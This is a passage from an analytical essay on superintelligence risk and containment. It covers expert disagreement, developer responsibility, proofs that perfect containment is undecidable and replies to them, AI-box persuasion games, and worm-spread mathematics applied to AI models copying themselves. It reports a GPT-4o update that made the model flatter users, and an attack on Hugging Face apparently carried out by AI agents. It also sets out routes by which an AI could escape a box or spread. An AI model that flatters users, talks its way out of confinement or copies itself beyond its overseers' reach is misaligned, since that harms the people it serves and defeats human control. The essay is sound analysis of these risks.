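This assumes that work today doesn't encourage others to join. When Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that it would attract more work later, he found that preparing for late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates came from a handful of colleagues, whose answers for the ratio of resources ranged from 1.4 to 30. He concluded only that the two kinds of work were roughly similar in value and that the early case might deserve more attention.

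His colleague Toby Ord thought that the best early work was often to set a direction and recruit people, leaving more of the detailed work for later. This is a sensible reply to the story about Turing, who could not have written a modern firewall in 1945 but could have persuaded a few people to think about who might want to break into a computer.

### Whether experts form two camps

Experts' guesses about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often called p(doom), vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0 per cent for LeCun, about 50 for Hinton and Christiano, and almost 100 for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. Altman, Amodei and Musk have given figures of about 10 to 25 per cent.

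These figures don't fall into two groups, but they don't refute Bostrom, because a p(doom) is a single value of P and his argument is about how P changes with effort. Someone who says 50 per cent might think that effort will decide the outcome, or that the problem is equally likely to be impossible or to solve itself, in which case effort makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy give almost the same figure, but only Yudkowsky thinks that researchers could solve the problem if they had enough time.

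In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) examined the beliefs behind such figures. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, one in six worked in industry, and fewer than one in ten worked on AI safety. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on objections AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

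Field found two worldviews, one in which AI is a controllable tool and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent. People who agreed that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to agree that the risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

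These are groups of beliefs that tend to go together, and many people hold some of each. In the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements.

The tool view resembles Bostrom's automatic camp. But the agent view doesn't match his hopeless camp well, because people who held it tended to give safety research a higher priority. Only 17 per cent of the sample agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Field did not ask how much the outcome would improve with more effort, so we can't tell from the survey whether anyone thinks P is flat.

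The survey has other limits. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the work. Field also found that the respondents least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned. In the sample, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea, illustrated by Bostrom's paperclip maker, that very different goals can all give an AI reasons to protect itself and gain power.

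Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. It could equally be that people who aren't worried don't read it, and the correlation was weak. Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None produced a clear change in opinion. This is some evidence that the disagreement isn't due only to missing information, though a short passage can't teach much.

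Bostrom's division also leaves out people who think the danger is real but would rather work on something else for now. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. About 70 per cent thought a standard argument for the danger pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent thought working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

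### What developers decide when they ignore safety

Researchers can put off work on future AI, but whoever builds a system today has to set its aims, permissions and oversight: what its training rewards, which files it can open and whether anyone checks what it does. Developers who don't think about safety still make these choices, but they make them according to cost, speed, sales or whatever the default is.

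An engineer installing an AI agent to tidy up her company's code might let it use her own account because setting up one with limited access would take an afternoon. The agent could then delete the customer database. She didn't intend to give it that ability, but she chose to save the afternoon rather than find out what the agent would be able to do.

Something similar happened with a model's aims in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model absurdly flattering. OpenAI hadn't intended this, but it had rewarded responses that users liked in the moment, and some of those were flattering. The company said afterwards that it had relied too much on this short-term feedback. Its release checks included no test for flattery, and some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but it released the update because users in trials liked it.

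It may be unfair to call every omission a choice. Someone who has never heard of a danger has not chosen to accept it, although she may have been careless not to ask. That excuse gets weaker as warnings accumulate. The developers of the most capable models have heard about the dangers of AI for years, often from their own staff, so if they neglect one, they have usually decided that something else matters more.

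The attendee might also object that nobody decides the aims of an emergent system. That is partly true, since developers can't simply write goals into a modern model. But they do choose what to reward, what to test for, and whether to release a model they don't understand. Similarly, a dog breeder can't choose each puppy's temperament, but he does choose the parents and whether to sell a puppy that bites. Even careful choices can lead to a dangerous result, so showing that neglect is a choice doesn't show that care will be enough.

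### Two excuses

Many philosophers accept the principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Immanuel Kant, which means that nobody has a duty to do something impossible. If nobody can control a superintelligence, its makers have no duty to control it, and it would be unfair to blame them for failing.

But the developers could have chosen not to make the AI. A pilot who takes off in a blindfold can't defend himself by saying that nobody could have landed the plane that way. The principle excuses only people who had no say in whether the AI existed, or who could not have known the danger. Nor does it excuse someone who merely suspects that control is impossible, because they have a duty to investigate first, just as a doctor has a duty to examine a patient before deciding that he is incurable.

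The other excuse is that someone else would have built it anyway. At the Royal Society, Bostrom asked Hinton why he was doing research he expected governments to abuse. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." In 2023, Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

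Sometimes this is true, and then it affects what a person should do. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the work with much more zeal. Williams thought it was far from obvious that George should accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Someone who cares only about results would probably tell him to take the job.

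Even then, George's reason for taking the job is that he will do less harm than the other man would, and that reason disappears if he works just as zealously. The same is true of an AI company that says a less careful rival would otherwise build the same system. This argument might justify building the system, but only if the company really is more careful, so it can't also justify neglecting safety.

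If this excuse were valid, it would also excuse harms for which someone is clearly responsible. If two firms each pour enough poison into a river to kill all the fish, each can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway, but nobody would conclude that neither firm was responsible.

American courts have started to deal with both excuses in cases about automated systems. In April 2019, a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let people use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they were watching. These alleged faults were in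 the system's permissions and oversight.

Tesla blamed the driver alone, because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. It also said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Even if that were true, Tesla could have prevented drivers from switching Autopilot on there. In August 2025 the jury found that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. It assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

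The jurors accepted that a company can be responsible for a limit it left out, even when someone else behaved worse. Their verdict doesn't settle a question in ethics, and Autopilot is far less capable than a superintelligence would be. In many American states, a person who claims a design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative existed, a requirement similar to the principle that "ought implies can". But some courts have allowed claims over products with no safer version, on the grounds that a product can be too dangerous to sell at all.

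Companies that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them. That reason is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has, and the kind of accident that worried Bostrom might leave no one alive to bring a lawsuit.

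## Whether containment is impossible in principle

If containing a superintelligence were mathematically impossible, no amount of work on containment would help. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues claimed to prove that it is impossible in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They made a slightly narrower claim from the same proof in the version published under the same title in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (2021). The proof builds on a result about ordinary programs that Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

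### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which a given program will do. For example, mathematicians believe that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but nobody has proved it. Someone could write a short program that tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops only when it finds an exception. Anyone who knew whether this program ever stops would know whether the mathematicians are right. Running it may not answer the question, because a program that is still going after a year could stop the next day.

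The halting problem is to write a single program that always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program, run on any given input, will stop. Turing proved that no such program can exist. Suppose one did, called Halt. It could then be used to write another program, called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop if run on its own text. Contrary runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no.

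Now she runs Contrary on its own text. If Halt's answer is that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is that Contrary will run forever, it stops. Halt is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single program can answer it correctly for every input. They can still answer many undecidable questions in particular cases. For example, a program that adds 2 and 2 will clearly stop.

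### A perfect test for harm

Alfonseca and his co-authors imagine a program called Harm(R, D). R is the program that an AI runs and D is its input, which for a superintelligence might be the state of the whole world. Harm returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it wouldn't. They assume that someone has managed to define harm precisely, which nobody has. The proof then goes as follows:

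1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
3. Running T in isolation hurts nobody, so HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and only then.
4. Use Harm to test HaltHarm. The result reveals whether T stops on I.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nobody can solve it, so nobody can write Harm.

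This proof is valid and of a standard kind. To apply it to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so whoever contained it would have to judge every program. They call a superintelligence containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise."

Those last words make the definition very strict. A guard who never lets anything out of the box has contained the AI very well in the usual sense, because he prevents all the harm that could come from outside contact. But he doesn't meet this definition, because he also blocks what is harmless. The proof rules out a perfect filter, one that stops everything harmful and nothing else.

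The preprint's abstract says that containment is impossible in principle, whereas the journal version says that "total containment" is. The journal version adds that people often tackle undecidable problems by accepting approximate answers, which at best would leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate." The Max Planck Society's announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, gave the public a broader claim. In it, co-author Iyad Rahwan says that the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable."

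### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and his colleagues also argue that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. Rice proved that any property of this kind is undecidable if some programs have it and others don't. For example, no program can determine, for every other program, whether that program ever outputs 7. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

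Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence probably depends on how a program works as well as on what it computes. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would think it less intelligent, even if its answers were the same. If intelligence does depend on how a program works, Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox considers the question open until someone defines intelligence more precisely.

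Fox makes a similar objection about containment. A program might write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give an innocent answer. Anyone watching the memory would learn the secret, so containment also depends on how a program works. But this objection doesn't refute the proof about Harm, which comes directly from the halting problem and doesn't use Rice's theorem. Fox still expects containment to be undecidable because people have talked their way out of simulated boxes, but that is evidence about persuasion and not about what programs can compute.

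Even if Alfonseca and his colleagues are right about recognising superintelligence, the result matters less than it seems. By Rice's theorem, no program can tell for every program whether it plays legal chess, but people find out how well a chess program plays by playing against it. Similarly, a machine could show that it can design a fusion reactor by designing one that works. It is much harder to show that a machine lacks an ability, because it may fail a test for some other reason, such as badly chosen questions or a motive to fail. This is a real difficulty for tripwires and for laws that apply only above some level of capability, but it does not come from Rice's theorem.

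### Particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied to the journal article within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers need to judge only the particular programs they build, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

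The argument about Harm applies equally to word processors. No program can tell, for every possible word processor, whether it will ever destroy its user's work, yet people write good ones. Alfonseca and his co-authors accept this, noting that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, but people are confident enough to use their phones. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and acknowledge that computability theory can't answer that question.

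One of their examples has since come to support CSER. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When the article appeared, the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others might have beaten it. In 2024 an online group of researchers and amateurs settled every five-state case without needing a general procedure. Their proof, which a computer checked, showed that none of the others beat it.

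But this took decades, for programs small enough to fit on an index card. One six-state program poses a problem similar to a famous unsolved question about whole numbers. So the proof doesn't rule out judging a particular AI, but doing so could still be far too hard.

CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program. Engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary code, and even an AI that could run anything would have reasons for running some programs and not others. These points are less reassuring for AI agents that routinely write and run their own code, because their operators can't list in advance which programs they will run. The operators can still require each program to pass a check before it runs.

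### Limited memory and cautious checkers

The halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers because, unlike Turing's machines, they have limited memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory can be in only 2ⁿ states. If nothing outside disturbs it, within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. An engineer can therefore find out whether it stops by running it for 2ⁿ steps. But this is impractical, because 2ⁿ is already about 10⁹⁰ for 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a laptop has many billions of bits.

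A more practical approach is to reject any program that a checker can't verify. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that users add to its core. Before one of them runs, a checker tries to establish that it will finish and will use only the memory it is allowed to. If the checker can't, the program doesn't run, even if it is harmless, and its author has to rewrite it. Operators can also set a time limit and reject any program the checker hasn't verified by then, which avoids much of what might make a containment algorithm unusable.

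Alfonseca and his colleagues are right that a checker like this must make some errors, but every one of them could be a false alarm. A checker that rejects every program, for example, never lets a harmful one through, although it is useless. The proof therefore allows for complete safety and implies only that a checker that never approves a harmful program must also reject some harmless ones.

### The parallel with computer viruses

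Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist and an early researcher of computer viruses, reached a very similar result in the 1980s. He defined a virus as a program that alters other programs to include a copy of itself, perhaps in a changed form, and proved that no program can always tell correctly whether another program is a virus. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that ran the detector on its own code and spread only if the verdict was "not a virus". The verdict would always be wrong, for the same reason that Halt is wrong about Contrary.

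Companies went on to sell antivirus software despite Cohen's proof, and it has been useful. It compares files with fragments of known viruses and monitors programs for suspicious behaviour. It misses some new viruses and raises false alarms. In April 2010 a McAfee update wrongly flagged an essential Windows file as a virus and disabled computers around the world. But people who gave up on detection because of the proof would have had their computers infected by many viruses that the software could have stopped.

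The parallel with antivirus software is encouraging about imperfect checks in general, but less so about checks on a superintelligence. When antivirus software misses a virus, its makers can study the infected machines and send out an update. If an AI escaped and nobody could recapture it, its developers might not get that chance. A low average error rate is also less reassuring against an intelligent opponent. Virus writers can test their work against popular scanners before they release it, and a capable AI might look for the cases its checker gets wrong.

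Cautious checkers handle this better because they approve only what they can verify. But if they can't verify any of the actions a powerful AI proposes, they will reject them all.

### Verifying something nobody wrote

Researchers can verify important software when programmers write it to be verified. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including the time spent on new tools.

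Proving that a modern AI model is safe is much harder, because nobody arranged its billions of parameters to make proofs easy. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved some safety properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had about 300 artificial neurons, and the team showed that such problems belong to a class for which no known method is fast in every case. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrow questions, such as whether a tiny change to a photograph could alter how a network labels it.

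It is also unclear what anyone should try to prove. Engineers can specify what advice an aircraft's collision-avoidance system should give when another plane is close and straight ahead, but nobody can write a comparable rule for "harms people". A proof about an AI's outputs also wouldn't cover what people do after reading them, unless it included a reliable model of human behavior.

Alfonseca and colleagues make a version of this argument. They write that verification works only for very restricted kinds of programs and inputs, and that people would want a superintelligence for problems such as epidemics and climate change, which can't be restricted in that way. This argument is more worrying than their theorem, though it isn't a proof. George Dyson, a historian of technology, goes further with his "law" that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently (cited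 in Rudnick, *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, 2019). This is a conjecture, but today's most capable models fit it fairly well.

CSER agrees that the consequences of running complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether the difficulty lies in logic or in engineering. If it lies in engineering, engineers can sometimes reduce it by changing the design.

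Engineers might, for instance, verify the system that confines the AI instead of the AI itself. This wouldn't require predicting what the AI will do, which the program Harm has to do. A verified operating system can keep a program out of memory it has no permission to use, no matter how clever the program is. This guarantee holds only if the hardware works as the proof assumes and the people outside the system don't change the permissions.

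In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy quotes two of the preprint's general remarks in a list of claims that AI is uncontrollable. He says there is an "absence of proofs or rigor" among such claims, and suggests that this is because they had not been through academic review. Neither remark is a theorem, but the preprint did contain a correct proof.

Yampolskiy also argues that a problem is unsolvable if solving it would require solving another unsolvable problem. This is true, but it helps his case only if control requires a perfect test for harm. People need such a test if they want absolute certainty without losing any of the AI's benefits, but not if they would accept sometimes blocking the AI's harmless actions.

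### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether these theorems apply when computers are limited. In 2025 Melo and colleagues proposed restricting AI to machines that are guaranteed to stop. In a 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita replies that this makes safety decidable only for one fixed machine at a time. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to show that no algorithm can check a safety property across every possible finite machine.

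He adds that even a single machine may take far too long to check. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, which he puts at about 10⁴⁴, so perfect play exists, but nobody could find it by checking them all. He concludes that no verifier can always be right while also recognising every safe system and finishing in a reasonable time. But engineers can accept a verifier that fails to recognise some safe systems, as the makers of the Linux checker did. They also need a guarantee only for the computers they use.

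Gumbau Mezquita's more original claim concerns AIs that rewrite themselves, using a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He argues that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even given that the current one is. If he is right, only a system that has stopped changing could be guaranteed to stay safe, and by his definition such a system is no longer general.

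This conclusion doesn't follow from his theorem, which covers only rules that would make at least one safe program unsafe. A developer could choose a different kind of rule, such as one that lets an AI rewrite any part of itself except a small program that blocks every message longer than 100 characters. The AI could keep changing forever, and its messages would still never exceed 100 characters.

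One of his examples also contradicts the claim. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule produces a new version that can answer only when the input is 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next step, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" will always be right. He does prove that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the rule would change its status as safe or unsafe. This result is weaker and matters much less to someone who starts with a program already known to be safe. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that his results don't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

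Like Yampolskiy, he argues that any AI able to supervise another would need a supervisor of its own. But checking work can be far easier than doing it. A short program can check a proof that took mathematicians years to find. If an AI had to supply a proof with every change it made to itself, the checker could stay simple. It is not yet known whether any AI could find such proofs for guarantees that people would care about.

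Rudnick tries to avoid the mathematics. He argues that a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any human, and that whoever limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is, so no human can control one. He considers a possible counterexample, the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which makes an infected ant climb a plant and bite down on a leaf, though the fungus is less intelligent than the ant. He replies that his premise is only about superintelligences. But this narrower premise is almost the same as his conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise too.

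Yampolskiy bases a related argument on Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's proof that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He infers that people can't regulate a mind far beyond their own, because they can't model it. However, a fuse protects a house without modelling the appliances, because it controls only the current and does so by cutting off the power. A box for an AI might be equally simple, but people would also lose what the AI could do for them.

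### The cost of a useful answer

The philosopher David Chalmers described this difficulty in 2010, when he suggested keeping advanced AIs in simulated worlds until people understood how they tended to behave. A "leakproof" world, from which no information escaped, would be pointless, because people could neither use the AI nor learn anything about it. Once people look inside, they receive information that may affect what they do. Fox adds that an AI with no information about the real world could not help with real problems.

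Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a superintelligence inside a metal cage that blocks all signals. They also mention Yampolskiy's proposal to let an AI answer only yes or no. This greatly narrows the channel, but an engineer who designs a bridge by asking 20 such questions still lets the AI choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, designs. She can check the chosen design with her own calculations, but her checks protect her less the more she relies on the AI for work she can't do herself.

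This argument shows that a useful AI must have some influence, but not that it must have enough to escape or do great harm. A prisoner's letters influence the people who read them, but most prisoners don't escape by writing them. The informal argument therefore needs the further premise that a superintelligence could escape or do great harm with very little influence.

The usual evidence for this premise is Yudkowsky's role-playing games, in which three of the five gatekeepers gave in. Even if those five had been a random sample of people, the result would fit a true rate of anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Yudkowsky later said that he won both games played for small stakes but only one of the three in which the gatekeeper stood to lose thousands of dollars.

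Fox reports that Justin Corwin got similar results in a larger number of games in 2002. A gatekeeper who knows it's a game and no real AI will get out may resist less. But a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky or Corwin. We can't learn from the games which difference matters more.

They also tested only one kind of confinement, in which a single person talked freely with the prisoner and could release him alone. A laboratory could require several people to agree, give nobody who talks to the AI the power to release it, or replace the conversation with a program. For example, if people want to know only whether a theorem is true, the AI can write a formal proof that nobody reads, and a simple checker can report whether the proof is valid. The people outside then learn a single fact, which they can trust without trusting the AI. But no program can check a new vaccine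 or an economic policy this way, so someone would have to read the AI's advice and decide whether to follow it.

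## The comparison with computer worms

The man at the Royal Society was pessimistic because people had failed to control computer worms. Cohen's proof that nobody can write a perfect virus detector doesn't settle whether the man was right, because a worm that gets past every detector will still die out if people remove it faster than it spreads. Epidemiologists had worked out the mathematics of how infections spread and die out long before computer worms existed.

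### Spreading against cleaning up

Let *i* be the share of vulnerable machines that a worm has infected. A standard equation for how it changes is

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi.

The left-hand side is the rate at which *i* changes. β is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect in an hour if all the others were uninfected. As the worm spreads, more of its attempts reach machines it has already infected, so only a share 1 − *i* of them succeed. γ is the rate at which people clean infected machines. If cleaning a machine takes a day on average, γ is 1/24 per hour. The equation assumes that a cleaned machine can catch the worm again, which is true if nobody fixes the flaw that let the worm in.

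When the worm first appears, *i* is close to 0, so 1 − *i* is close to 1 and the equation is roughly di/dt = (β − γ)i. If γ is greater than β, di/dt is negative and the worm dies out, because people clean the average infected machine before it infects another. If β is greater, the worm spreads until it runs short of new machines. It levels off when di/dt = 0 in the full equation, which gives β(1 − i) = γ, so i = 1 − γ/β. At that level, new infections replace the machines that people clean, and the worm persists.

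*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted this equation, without the clean-up term, to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web-server software in July 2001. The paper put β at about 1.8 per hour, so the number of infected machines doubled every ln 2 / 1.8 hours, or 23 minutes, while most vulnerable machines were still uninfected. At that rate, the worm would take about seven hours to spread from one machine to half of the 360,000 it eventually infected.

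People would have had to clean infected machines within 33 minutes on average (1/1.8 of an hour) for Code Red to die out. If they had taken a day, it would have persisted on about 98 per cent of the vulnerable machines. Estimates of its speed vary, and IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet* gives a doubling time of 37 minutes, which implies a β of about 1.1.

Fixing the flaw works better than cleaning up infected machines, because a fixed machine can't catch the worm again. If a share *p* of the machines already have the fix, the worm initially grows at a rate of β(1 − p) − γ, so it dies out if *p* is greater than 1 − γ/β. With a β of 1.8 and a clean-up time of one day, about 98 per cent of owners would have had to install the fix in advance.

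### Five outbreaks

| Worm | Machines infected | Speed | What stopped or slowed it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, November 1988 | Several thousand | Spread widely overnight | Programmers took it apart and circulated fixes; many sites disconnected | Very little after a few days |
| Code Red, July 2001 | About 360,000 | Doubled every 23 to 37 minutes | Its own calendar, which told it to stop spreading on the 20th | It resumed on 1 August; thousands of machines still had the flaw six weeks after the outbreak |
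| Slammer, January 2003 | About 75,000 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | It filled the networks it used; operators blocked its traffic and restarted machines | Stray copies circulated for years |
| Conficker, November 2008 | Millions | Took weeks | Defenders cut it off from its makers | Nearly a million infected machines six years later |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Over 200,000 | Spread worldwide within a day | A researcher accidentally found an off switch | Variants without the off switch |

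Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, lost control of his own worm. It copied itself much more often than he had intended, and the extra copies brought machines to a standstill. A friend sent an anonymous apology with instructions for stopping it, but the overloaded networks delayed the message until it was of little use. Many sites had disconnected themselves to escape the worm, so they couldn't receive the fixes that others were circulating.

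Slammer spread too fast for anyone to react. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that it reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, so to stop the growth, people would have had to clean the average machine within about 12 seconds of infection. Growth slowed after roughly three minutes, but only because many networks could not carry more of the worm's traffic. Restarting a machine removed the worm, which existed only in memory, but the machine could be reinfected unless its owner had also installed the fix.

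The defenders against Conficker largely kept its makers from using the machines it had infected, though they couldn't clean most of those machines. Each day the worm generated a list of web addresses where it would look for its makers' instructions, and the defenders registered those addresses first. In the spring of 2009 the makers raised the number of addresses from 250 a day to 50,000, so the defenders recruited domain registries around the world to help.

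WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to track the infection, not knowing that the worm was designed to stop if it got an answer. Registering it slowed the outbreak within hours, but other versions lacked this feature, and in August 2018 one of them halted production at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker.

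### Minutes, and nearly every path

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked how good a defence would have to be to contain such outbreaks. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. About one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine took 20 minutes on average to find its first victim. This gives a β of about 3.0 per hour, somewhat higher than the real worm's.

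They compared blacklisting, which refuses all traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, which recognises the worm's code and blocks it wherever it comes from. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept the worm to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in at least 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks. Using the average outbreak would have hidden the worst ones. With no defence, the worm reached 55 per cent of its targets in four hours on average, but more than 80 per cent in a few outbreaks.

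Blacklisting worked only if defenders acted within 20 minutes of each infection. A blacklisted machine does no more harm than a clean one, so in the equation γ is greater than β only if defenders blacklist each machine before it infects another. Content filtering gave defenders two hours to act, because a single description of the worm blocks every copy.

Faster worms leave defenders much less time. When each infected machine tried 1,000 addresses a second, defenders had two minutes to contain the worm, even with content filtering. At that rate, the number of infected machines would double about every eight seconds, almost exactly Slammer's speed. Slammer appeared about two months before Moore and colleagues presented their study.

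These results are for a defence in which every machine takes part. Moore and colleagues also tried more realistic arrangements, with filters that began working after two hours. When three-quarters of customer networks used the filters, the worm still reached over 25 per cent of its targets. When the 40 best-connected internet providers used them instead, it reached less than 5 per cent, because those providers carry much of other networks' traffic. But a worm ten times as fast reached 18 per cent even when the 100 best-connected providers reacted instantly, because it could still spread through the roughly 1 per cent of paths between vulnerable machines that those providers didn't cover.

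### The kind of control that failed

Nobody could recall the worms in any of the five outbreaks, though Morris's friend tried within hours. People did confine the worms in each case, and so had some control over the harm. Conficker, for example, infected millions of machines, but its makers got little use out of them.

These worms exploited flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, but millions of people and companies had not installed the fixes. Microsoft had released them about a month before Code Red, six months before Slammer, a month before Conficker and two months before WannaCry. Even during the Code Red outbreak, when the danger was in the news, it took 16 days for most of the affected machines to get the fix.

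Making protection the default helped when Microsoft finally did it in 2004. An update to Windows XP switched on a firewall, which blocks unexpected incoming connections, and pushed users towards automatic updates. A firewall lowers β by hiding vulnerable machines from the worm. Outbreaks like those of 2001 to 2003 became rarer, though Conficker and WannaCry still followed.

This record supports Bostrom more than the attendee. Better defences helped, though they were never perfect, and people could have put many of them in place earlier. But people were able to learn from Morris, Code Red and Slammer, which were far less harmful than what Bostrom feared and could not change their methods when a defence worked.

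### A much larger thing to copy

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and each copy fitted into a single packet of data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, more than two and a half billion times as much. Sending it at 100 megabits a second, a decent home speed, would take about 22 hours.

If each copy needs 22 hours to make another, β is at most about 0.045 per hour. Defenders would then stop the spread if they removed the average copy within 22 hours, whereas with Slammer they had 12 seconds. This protection is much weaker between data centres, where the same model would take 80 seconds to copy over a link of 100 gigabits a second.

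A model also needs suitable hardware. A terabyte of parameters requires roughly eight high-end AI chips, while the graphics card in a home computer usually has 8 to 24 gigabytes of memory. Slammer, by contrast, could run on any computer with the vulnerable Microsoft software. Few machines can run a very large model, so a copy would have to search much longer to find one. The owners of those machines are also more likely to notice an intruder, since the chips are expensive and usually busy.

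A smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, can be compressed to about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card and takes less than 20 minutes to send over the same home connection. How easily models could spread therefore depends on how small they can be and still break into other machines. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that cheap, freely available models might be only months away from spreading by themselves across gadgets such as smart TVs and ovens, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Few ovens have 14 gigabytes of free memory, so this would require still smaller models to become much more capable, gadgets to get better hardware, or both.

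### Hosted models and copied weights

An AI agent can be a small program that sends requests to a model on a company's servers and acts on the replies, so it doesn't have to carry the model with it. Security researchers have already built experimental worms that use AI models. An agent of this kind might spread as quickly as an ordinary worm, but it depends on the company that hosts the model. If the company blocks its account or shuts down the model, the remaining copies are no more capable than an ordinary worm.

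The company first has to know that it should act. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. A host could also find it hard to pick out dangerous requests among millions of ordinary ones, especially if the dangerous ones came through many stolen accounts. It could still shut down the model for everyone, though that would be expensive.

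If somebody copies the weights, the host no longer has this option. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to a model called LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. A developer that deliberately publishes its weights also gives up the ability to recall them.

Open weights are harder to recall than a worm in one respect, because people want to keep them. Most people whose computers had Conficker would have been glad to remove it. On the other hand, a file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, so millions of copies don't amount to millions of active AIs. Governments and cloud companies could still limit who runs the largest models, because those need many chips, but they have much less control over a model that runs on a gaming computer.

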